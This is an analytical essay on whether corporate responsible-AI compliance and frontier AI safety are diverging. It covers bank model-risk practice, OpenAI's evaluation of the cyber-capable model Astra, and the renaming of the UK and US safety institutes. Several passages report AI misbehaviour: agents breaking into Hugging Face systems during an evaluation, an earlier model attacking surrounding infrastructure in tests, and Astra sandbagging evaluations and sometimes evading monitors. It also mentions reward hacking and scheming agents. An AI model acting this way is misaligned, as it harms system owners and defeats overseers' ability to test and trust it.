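# Are corporate responsible-AI compliance and frontier AI safety growing apart?

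## What responsible-AI compliance and frontier safety each cover

Responsible-AI compliance is a company's work to make its AI systems meet laws, standards and its own principles on fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Frontier safety is work to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. People call both "AI governance" or "AI safety", so a newcomer can mistake one for the other.

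Most compliance work takes place inside deployers, organisations that use an AI system, often one that another company built. Typical deployers are banks, insurers, hospitals and large employers. Frontier safety centres on frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It deals with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass casualties. This harm might come from a dangerous capability, a model ability that could substantially help cause mass harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. It might also come from loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

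### Where the two kinds of work came from

Compliance took many of its concepts from research on fairness. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes AI ethics as an academic field that draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Its researchers look for bias in data and models, ask who should be accountable for an algorithm's mistakes, and try to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect.

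Regulators and companies turned similar concerns into written principles. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, and the Hong Kong and Dutch authorities issued comparable lists in 2019. According to MAS's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a review of practice at banks, some banks then mapped their own principles to specific controls, and the controls to the departments responsible for them.

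Responsible-AI compliance drew much of its staff and paperwork from privacy compliance. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025), a survey with case studies from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the software company Credo AI, describes how this happened at the payments company Mastercard. Its privacy and data-strategy teams saw the need for an AI governance framework while preparing for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Mastercard merged their efforts into one AI governance programme in 2022, after almost five years of joint work. This route seems to be common. IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* cites a survey in which more than half of the respondents designing an approach to AI governance were building it on a privacy programme, and more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments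 to manage AI risk. The true shares may be lower, because an association of privacy professionals will tend to hear from companies where privacy staff lead.

Academic AI ethicists and corporate compliance officers do related but different work, so evidence about one group is weak evidence about the other. An ethics researcher can ask whose interests a system serves, conclude that nobody should build it, and publish that criticism. A compliance officer works for a company that wants to use the system, and has to produce records that show an auditor or regulator that the use meets particular rules. Much of what ethicists recommend, such as giving affected communities a part in design, may never reach a compliance checklist. Ethicists, in turn, have little interest in much of compliance, such as recording which version of a vendor's model is in use.

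Roytburg and Miller trace frontier safety to arguments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom reasoned that superintelligence could turn out either very well or catastrophically, so research on aligning it with human aims has to come first. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence developed with current methods would be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. Effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources, also shaped the field by treating the reduction of such risks as a moral priority.

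*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned the worry into tasks for machine-learning researchers. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which might break a vase while crossing the room (a negative side effect) or find a way to collect its reward without cleaning anything (reward hacking). Its owners cannot check every action, so they need a way to supervise it with limited time and attention (scalable oversight). The robot should be able to try new things without doing damage. It should also behave sensibly in a building unlike the one where it learned, a difficulty researchers call distributional shift.

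Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, which published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Such a framework is a developer's policy that ties capability thresholds to required tests and safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

### How a compliance programme works

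A compliance programme starts with an inventory. The banks in the MAS review offer a detailed example because they had managed statistical models for years and extended the same routines to AI. A bank first has to decide what counts as AI. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method in lending, is classed as AI in some accounts and as ordinary statistics in others. The staff who oversee model risk often settle doubtful cases. Each system then gets an entry with its purpose, jurisdiction, owners, approvals and use of personal data, plus the provider and model version if the bank bought it. The entry also limits where the system can be used, since approval in one country does not carry over to another, where the data and assumptions may differ.

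The next step is risk classification. Most of the banks considered how complex or novel a system was, how far they relied on it without a person checking, and how much harm it could do to the bank, its customers or others. The resulting rating determines how much testing and monitoring the system gets. EU law does some of this classification in advance. It defines a high-risk system as one whose use, such as hiring or credit scoring, can seriously affect people's safety or rights.

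An impact assessment then sets out whom the system might affect and how. Fuelle and Sentinella found that companies often make one by adding questions about AI to an existing privacy form. Legaltech News (2025) published an account of organisations adapting the GDPR's data protection impact assessment to the fundamental rights assessment in the EU AI Act. This saves effort, but a form designed to catch misuse of personal data can miss other harms, such as unfair treatment of applicants whose records were handled lawfully.

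Documentation has to cover where the data came from, how the developers processed it, what design they chose and how it performed in tests, in enough detail for an independent party to reproduce the work. At the banks MAS reviewed, higher-risk systems went through independent validation before launch, while the rest usually needed only a colleague's review. Approval may rest with a committee. Mastercard, for example, sends anything potentially high-risk to a council of senior leaders co-chaired by its chief privacy officer and its chief AI and data officer.

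After launch, staff monitor the system for drift, the gradual shift of incoming data away from the data they tested it on. This is the same problem as the cleaning robot's distributional shift, one of several that the two fields study under different names. After a significant change, the system needs further validation and approval. A 2026 handbook from a consortium convened by MAS also calls for contingency plans before deployment, according to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*.

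Some companies also use assurance, such as audits and certification, in which an independent party checks that claims about a system or an organisation are true. They can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that sets out how an organisation must run a process but not how safe the product must be.

### How a frontier developer decides

A compliance team starts from a particular use of AI, while a frontier developer starts from an ability and asks what a model could do in anyone's hands, or on its own. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold needs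 adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.

OpenAI went through the whole sequence in August and September 2026 with a model called Astra. A model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

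OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further evaluation that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

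The safeguards had to cover both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. Weeks earlier, AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal with limited human direction) had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation at OpenAI. The company trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. These results come from OpenAI's own test conditions and cannot establish how Astra would act in every setting its users devise.

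OpenAI then had to decide whether to train further and whether to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI itself judged the remaining risk low enough for release.

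OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November for the next models in the series, again covers dangerous capabilities first and then safeguards, so the Astra sequence was more than an emergency measure. Other developers take different approaches. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy around published safety goals and reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it, which is a much weaker commitment than a duty to pause (Anthropic, 2026, version history). Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside review of the risk reports.

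Frontier developers also have ordinary legal duties, so their staff do compliance work, and some of it concerns catastrophic risk. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) explains how its safety practices line up with California's law on frontier models and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### A loan application and the model underneath

Suppose a bank uses a frontier developer's language model to read loan applications and recommend which to accept. The bank has bought access to the model and added its own instructions and lending criteria.

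The bank's compliance staff check whether the tool wrongly refuses applicants, refuses some groups more often without good reason, leaks financial data, or makes decisions that nobody can explain to the customer. The people at risk are mostly identifiable, since they applied for a loan. The bank may also suffer bad debts, fines or lost trust. The developer's safety staff check whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, or might itself break into other systems. Such an event might harm a great many people, most of whom would have had no dealings with the bank or the developer.

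The bank also has better evidence before launch than the frontier developer. It has years of past applications and knows which borrowers defaulted. It can test the tool on old cases that were not used to build it, then compare error rates between groups. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it can still estimate how often the tool will go wrong. The frontier developer has no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. It can measure what the model does in arranged tests, but must then reason about who might misuse that ability and how well the defences would hold. The Astra findings add a further difficulty, because a test is weaker evidence if the model can hide its ability during it. Bank validators have never had to consider that possibility with a conventional credit score.

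If the loan tool turns out to be unfair, the bank can switch it off, send the applications back to human loan officers and reopen past refusals. These steps don't change the underlying model, which thousands of other customers may be using. The model's developer can act earlier and more widely by halting training, delaying release or restricting functions, possibly before the bank has heard of the model. But the developer can no longer withdraw a model once outsiders have copied its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

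Success at one level is little evidence of success at the other. A loan tool could treat every group fairly while running on a model that can break into hardened systems, and a weak model with no dangerous capabilities could still unjustly deny loans to thousands of people. The developer cannot see whether a postcode in the bank's data is standing in for ethnicity, and the bank has neither the means nor much reason to test whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. EU law treats the credit-scoring tool as a high-risk system and separately regulates the underlying model if it carries systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

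Bank supervisors disagree on how much AI their guidance should cover. In April 2026, the bulletin *Model Risk Management* from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, announced new guidance issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance covers models that banks buy from vendors but excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-moving. Banks that ignore it will face no supervisory criticism. The bulletin also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. If the example bank were American, the new guidance would cover its old scoring formula but not its new language model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative tools are still subject to the general risk management expectations for all banks. Singapore's guidelines are broader. MAS issued them in October 2026 for all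 financial institutions and all forms of AI, explicitly including generative AI and agents, as Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records.

### What "diverging" can mean

People who say the two fields are diverging may be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

One claim is that different people do the two kinds of work, with different training, employers and professional circles. The best-known figures come from Roytburg and Miller, who analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The separation is less complete than those figures suggest, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mix of safety and ethics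 terms across their work. The study also pools its years, so it doesn't show whether the gap was growing. It covers conference authors, few of whom do corporate compliance work such as running a bank's AI inventory.

Compliance and frontier safety use many of the same methods. Both classify risks, test before release, keep records and monitor afterwards. But the content of the tests differs greatly, and a person who can check a credit model for bias may not know how to judge an attack on a browser. Some developers include compliance topics in their frontier frameworks. METR notes that NVIDIA's framework lists unlawful discrimination at scale beside cyberattacks and weapons, and that Cohere's covers illegally discriminatory outputs.

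The remaining claim is displacement, meaning that growth in one kind of work leaves less money, staff, attention or political room for the other. Critics of frontier safety have long made a version of this claim, arguing that concern with speculative catastrophes draws talent and funding away from work on harms that people already suffer. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Separate staff and methods do not prove displacement, because a bank that hires a fairness specialist and a developer that hires a biosecurity specialist may be drawing on different budgets and different pools of candidates. To show displacement, one has to find a budget, a career, time on a legislature's schedule or a regulator's staff that could have gone to either kind of work but went to only one.

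There are three competing views of how responsible-AI compliance and frontier safety are related. The first is that they are separate fields, with different risks, people and tools, and are moving further apart. The second is that compliance builds what frontier safety needs, such as record-keeping habits, trained staff, auditors and legal powers. The third is that at least one displaces the other because money, attention and political will are scarce.

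## The view that the two fields are separate and moving apart

People who see the two fields as separate disagree about whether the separation does harm. Some think it is a sensible division of labour between specialists, while others think it leaves each group without knowledge the other has. The evidence for both positions comes mostly from government institutes and academic research, with very little from inside ordinary companies.

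### Separation as a division of labour

The argument for dividing the work starts from the loan example, in which the bank and the developer can each fix problems the other cannot see. If one team covered both kinds of problem, lending specialists would have to learn about pathogens and biosecurity specialists about lending law, and neither group would get better at its own job. The two jobs also call for different rules on secrecy. A tester who finds out how a model could help someone make a biological weapon should tell as few people as possible, while an auditor who finds that a bank refuses loans to one ethnic group without good reason should make sure the applicants hear about it.

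Some practitioners now make this distinction explicitly. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (2026), Ashley Casovan, who runs that center at IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, describes a panel on AI assurance at an IAPP congress in Brussels. She spoke alongside people from Microsoft and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In discussion, the panel came to distinguish "catastrophic" from "high-risk". The speakers accepted that both kinds of risk need research and mitigation, though there was some worry that fear of catastrophe can overshadow current problems.

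"High-risk" and "catastrophic" are easy to confuse because they sound like points on one scale. EU law classifies systems by their use, so a program that sorts job applications can be high-risk even if it is simple and could never harm anyone except the applicants. A thorough assessment of that program would not pick up catastrophic dangers in the underlying model, because the assessor is looking at the applicants and the job. A manager who takes "catastrophic" to mean "very high-risk" might wrongly expect it to.

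Casovan also sees a regional difference. Catastrophic risk is still the main topic of discussion in the US, particularly on the coasts, while people elsewhere tend to pay more attention to systems already in use. Companies in Europe are approaching the deadline for the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, and the Brussels sessions went into technical detail. One covered the evidence an assessor will want under EN 18286, a new European standard on quality management. Part of this difference may come from people's circumstances more than their beliefs, since companies facing a legal deadline will naturally discuss it, and several frontier developers have their offices in American coastal cities.

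Her article is an opinion column based on her own conversations and travels, so it is much better evidence of how practitioners talk than of how they work. It does contain a point against the idea that the fields are moving apart. Casovan thinks compliance professionals at a privacy conference would have been less interested in a panel on assurance a few months earlier, and she connects the change to calls for auditors inside frontier developers. She also finds that both camps want people to direct AI development, stay involved throughout a system's life and carry out independent evaluations. But these aims are so broad that two groups could share them and never do the same work.

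### The UK institute's change of remit

Governments have divided their institutions along similar lines. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, as the AI Security Institute. His department announced in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It would study how AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

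Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to discrimination. This is the clearest official statement of the division of labour. Kyle added that risks might come from the models themselves, a possibility the press release did not mention, as well as from malicious users. Loss of control therefore remained part of the institute's work, even though the word "security" might suggest only threats from hostile people.

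The arrangement makes sense only if someone does the other half of the work. A challenge that supports other people's projects differs from a permanent team of scientists who test models, and Kyle's letter mentions no equivalent team for bias.

Several outside experts objected, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who is quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It interpreted the partnership as a turn towards military uses of frontier AI, and warned that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities threaten national security. A Tech Policy Press article, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*, argues more broadly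 that governments now direct research at harms that threaten the state and neglect bias and discrimination, which are among the best-documented harms.

The UK's list of crimes partly supports that charge. Like discrimination, fraud and child sexual abuse already happen and harm individuals, but Kyle included them in the institute's remit and left discrimination out. So the UK has separated crime and security from fairness, and that division only roughly matches the one between frontier safety and compliance.

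It is also unclear how much changed. Kyle (2025) told Parliament in his statement *AI Security Institute* that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said security had been its focus from the start. If they are right, the division is older than the new name, and the renaming did not widen it. According to The Independent's headline, the agency dropped a focus that, by Kyle's account, it never had. A list of the institute's projects before and after February 2025 would be better evidence than either side's description of them.

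### What the US institute dropped

The American changes are harder to interpret as a split between the two fields, because the first change removed terms from both. The consortium that NIST (2023), the US standards agency, set up to support its AI Safety Institute had a place for both kinds of work. NIST wanted methods for measuring "safe and trustworthy" AI, particularly the most capable models, and the expertise it asked members for included responsible AI and socio-technical methods, which study a system together with the people and institutions around it.

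In March 2025 NIST sent the members a revised research agreement. Smith (2025), drawing on reporting by Wired, writes in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* lists the same terms but says they were deleted from the members' objectives. The new agreement gave priority to reducing "ideological bias", whereas the earlier one had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in what models produce.

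Three months later, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In it, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would also assess foreign AI systems and look for hidden backdoors in them. Its tasks do not include fairness or loss of control.

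The centre's name changed for a second time in autumn 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and the centre's title now includes "Super Intelligence". The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is otherwise almost the same as in 2025. The centre's staff still work on recognisable frontier safety problems. NIST has published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "uplift", usually taken to mean how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it.

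So both fields lost their vocabulary, but dangerous capabilities stayed on the centre's list of tasks and discrimination did not. The administration kept the words "bias" and "fairness" but used them for another purpose. Michigan Public (2025) reported in July 2025 that President Trump had barred federal agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias, which his order identified with ideas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The White House also planned to remove references to diversity, climate change and misinformation from federal guidelines on AI risk. The bias this order forbids is quite different from the bias a compliance officer looks for when testing whether a hiring tool rejects too many women.

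Frontier safety has not thrived in the meantime. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The US centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The consortium has a new name, and NIST now wants it to work on innovation and adoption.

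Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, interprets the first renaming as a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. This interpretation fits the American record better than the view that the two fields are moving apart. Advocates of caution about catastrophe and advocates of accountability for present harms both lost ground to people who wanted faster development, although work on national security threats continued.

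### Separation as a harmful split

Roytburg and Miller make the fullest case that the separation does damage. They argue that safety and ethics researchers both criticize unrestrained AI development, but that each group gives policymakers an incomplete idea of what it would mean for AI to serve human values. For example, they say the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Kyle cited in his letter, concentrates on technical control and existential risk and largely neglects bias. They find the opposite fault in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which gives detailed guidance on fairness but few technical solutions, and nothing on long-term catastrophic risk.

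Roytburg and Miller also think each group has tools the other could use. Safety researchers have developed mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which could help an auditor find out why a system treats groups differently. Ethics researchers have methods for involving affected people in design, which could help decide whose values a supervised model should follow. They suggest a joint benchmark on which a model would have to both resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) and treat groups fairly.

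One obstacle they describe is an engineer's complaint that ethicists' recommendations are too vague to build into a model. A programmer cannot tell from a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change. This obstacle may be smaller inside companies, because compliance staff have already had to turn principles into specific controls, as some banks in Singapore did.

To measure the separation, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from the proceedings of twelve conferences. Four cover machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy AI. They kept any paper that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact". Many of these were irrelevant, so they had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard any paper whose main topic was neither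 safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of safety and ethics terms it matched. A score of 1 meant a paper was pure safety, 0 meant it was pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. In total, 44.6% of the papers were pure safety, 45.9% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored each author in the same way, using all of the author's papers, and limited the network analysis to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

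Their main measure is homophily, the share of links in a network that join two members of the same group. In the author network, a link joins two people who have written a paper together. In the paper network, it joins two papers that share an author. Two groups of equal size that mixed at random would have a homophily of about 50%. Roytburg and Miller found 83.1% for authors and 71.2% for papers.

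They compared these results with two null models, artificial versions of the network in which any separation would arise by chance. The first kept the network as it was but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. The second kept each author's number of links but randomised who was linked to whom. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the real network's homophily was higher than chance could plausibly explain.

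### How half the authors can be mixed and the network still divided

Fifty-one percent of authors with at least two papers count as mixed. It is hard to see how 83.1% of links can stay within one group if about half of these authors belong to both.

The published percentages suggest that Roytburg and Miller's calculation put every author in one of two groups, safety or ethics, with no third group for mixed authors. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' links went to other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links went to other ethics authors. If there were 100 links between the groups, these percentages would imply about 277 links within safety and about 214 within ethics. That makes 491 internal links out of 591, or 83.1%, which matches the reported total. The sum would not work with a third group. The same method gives the right total for the paper network.

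Roytburg and Miller most likely assigned each mixed author to whichever side was stronger in that person's work. If they had left the mixed authors out, homophily would have been 100%, because coauthors both get their paper's score, so someone with only safety papers can never share a paper with someone who has only ethics papers. If so, the 83.1% does not describe collaboration between people "exclusively focused" on one field, as they put it, because many of those people had used terms from both.

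The total is higher than the figure for either group because a link between a safety author and an ethics author counts once in the total but lowers both groups' percentages. From a researcher's point of view, the separation is milder than the headline figure suggests, since more than a quarter of safety authors' links and almost a third of ethics authors' links went to the other group. More than half of the links from safety papers went to papers outside safety.

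The label "mixed" is not strong evidence of integration either. An author with ten safety papers counts as mixed after using one ethics term once. Only 18.3% of all authors were mixed. Most had a single paper in the collection, and the mixed share naturally rises with the number of papers per author. A paper that matched only one term cannot be mixed.

A more serious problem is that the labels and the links come from the same papers. Suppose two authors have two papers each, one of them written together, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. If another toss settles any tie, the two authors will get the same label 62.5% of the time, even though neither chose a coauthor by field. Assigning the labels at random removes this built-in connection, so the real network would look more divided than the null model even if researchers were indifferent to the divide. A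 fairer test would label each author using only papers other than the one that forms the link. Some separation would probably remain, because 83.1% is well above the 62.5% in this simple example, but the study doesn't show how much.

The finding about bridges is weaker still. In the abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of the papers, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With the safety and ethics labels assigned at random, the figure is 86.4%. Almost all of this concentration therefore comes from the usual pattern of co-authorship, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, and very little comes from the divide between the fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that the bridges collapse unusually fast when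 they remove the best-connected authors. But after they removed 200 authors, the top 5% still lay on 50.8% of the paths, compared with 47.5% with random labels, and the two figures had fallen by similar amounts.

Distances between authors show a similar pattern. When a safety researcher was paired with an ethics researcher, 16.9% of pairs were within five co-authorship steps of each other, fewer than the 21.5% expected with random labels. However, the share was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%, because the ethics network is less tightly connected than the safety network.

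### From conference authors to compliance departments

The keyword lists do not match the boundary between frontier safety and compliance. Roytburg and Miller count "explainability", "testing" and "validation" as safety terms, although bank validators deal with all three. They count "AI governance" and "AI regulation" as ethics terms, so a paper on regulating catastrophic risk could be classified as mixed or even as pure ethics. The language model's instructions used a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of safety research, but much of the work on reducing such content has little to do with mass casualties or loss of control.

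The study leaves out most compliance staff, as well as safety specialists at frontier developers who publish only on their company's website. The results can still matter to companies, because if the people who invent fairness tests rarely work with those who invent tests for dangerous capabilities, a company that wants both may have to buy or build them separately. But the study measures who writes papers together, so it cannot show whether a bank's AI governance team ever talks to its model supplier's safety staff, or whether either team would do better work if they did. Its authors infer the harm from what policy documents leave out.

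The homophily figure also doesn't show that the fields are moving apart, because it combines data from all the years. Roytburg and Miller chart the growth of both kinds of research year by year, but not how separate the two are. Calculating homophily for each year from the same data would give a first answer about researchers. For companies, someone would have to ask the same compliance and safety teams over several years whom they consult and whose tests they use.

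## The view that compliance builds what frontier safety needs

Compliance teams and frontier safety teams may be useful to each other even if they rarely speak. On the second view, every company that brings its AI systems into compliance helps build institutions that frontier safety will need.

On this view, compliance creates inventories of AI systems, named owners, incident reports, procedures for stopping a system, auditors who know how to examine AI, and boards with experience of asking about it. Frontier safety needs all of these, since a developer also has to know which models it is running, who can halt a training run and what went wrong last time. These resources take years to build, so growth in compliance makes them available for frontier safety sooner.

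The claim that they are slow to build has good support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' frameworks against criteria adapted from nuclear power and aviation, and the scores are low. Those industries had decades to develop their practices. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list training auditors quickly without lowering standards among the most urgent challenges. They also note that oversight of other technologies often began only after a major disaster, which is a reason to start early.

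Compliance guidance might also affect frontier developers through the courts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a lack of care because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The paper argues that a court could likewise treat NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk as evidence of reasonable care. The guidance advises having a plan to halt any generative AI system that poses an unacceptable risk, and in 2025 many frontier developers appeared not to have one. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 show that at least one developer can now stop when it chooses to.

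The last step of the argument is the weakest. A hospital's inventory of its own AI systems is of no use to OpenAI. Trained staff, auditing firms, reporting forms and regulators' experience could transfer from compliance to frontier safety. But compliance shortens the wait for what frontier safety needs only if they do transfer and the skills are the right ones.

### Pressure from customers

Compliance might also influence developers through their sales. A bank that has to explain its loan tool to a supervisor needs evidence about the underlying model, and the developer holds much of that evidence. If enough customers refuse to buy without it, the developer has a commercial reason to provide it.

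Brundage and colleagues make this case for independent audits of frontier developers. Most buyers cannot evaluate a frontier model themselves, so a shared audit would save them work, and developers that passed would have an advantage with governments and regulated industries. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less. Insurers could also push developers toward audits. Some now exclude harm from AI altogether, and audits would give them data to price it. But much of this is still a hope, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments start writing audit requirements into their purchasing rules.

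A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests that customers are not yet getting the safety evidence they need from frontier developers. It imagines a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a frontier AI agent to write code for its products, and has to consider whether the agent might be scheming, that is, secretly pursuing aims of its own. It needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Part of that argument concerns the model, so RobotCorp would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the model alone. The researchers chose scheming partly because Google DeepMind had published something that could serve as one. But they conclude that frontier developers do not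 currently make such safety cases available to customers.

RobotCorp is fictional, so the example is not evidence of what real buyers ask for or how developers respond. It also favours the customer-pressure argument, because sabotaged code would injure people who work with RobotCorp's own products. Customers will press hardest on risks they would bear themselves, such as errors, data leaks and misbehaving agents, and much less on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Governments are the main exception, since they buy AI and also have to deal with harm to the public.

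### Safety research as ordinary engineering

Skills and methods should pass more easily between the two fields if their technical problems are similar. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary safety engineering, and that people are wrong to equate it with preventing human extinction.

They searched two research databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a word related to some stage of a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383 papers after dropping any that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow domain.

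Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example a classifier that fails when its data contain wrong labels. Lack of monitoring was second, and misspecification, where developers misunderstand what a system needs to do, was third. The other types were lack of control enforcement, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks, shifting data and undesirable behaviour. Undesirable behaviour was the smallest group, and included the papers on existential risk and work on agents that resist correction. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), Kasirzadeh adds that about two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete remedy.

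These proportions depend heavily on how the search was done. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so searching for it brings in papers on noisy data whose authors may never have thought about catastrophe. The review also leaves out most preprints, online forums and developers' own research, where much frontier safety work appears, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. The search ended on 1 November 2023, within two months of the first frontier safety framework. The review is good evidence that plenty of safety research deals with ordinary engineering, but poor evidence of how much frontier safety research does. It is even weaker evidence about compliance, because its exclusion of narrow domains probably removed some of the papers that a bank or hospital would find most useful.

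Even a shared method may have to meet a different standard in each field. Machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, can be used to protect privacy by deleting personal information, or by a frontier developer to remove dangerous knowledge. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing techniques suppress harmful capabilities in most situations, but hostile users can easily restore them through prompts or further training. That is a serious weakness when a single successful attacker could cause a catastrophe.

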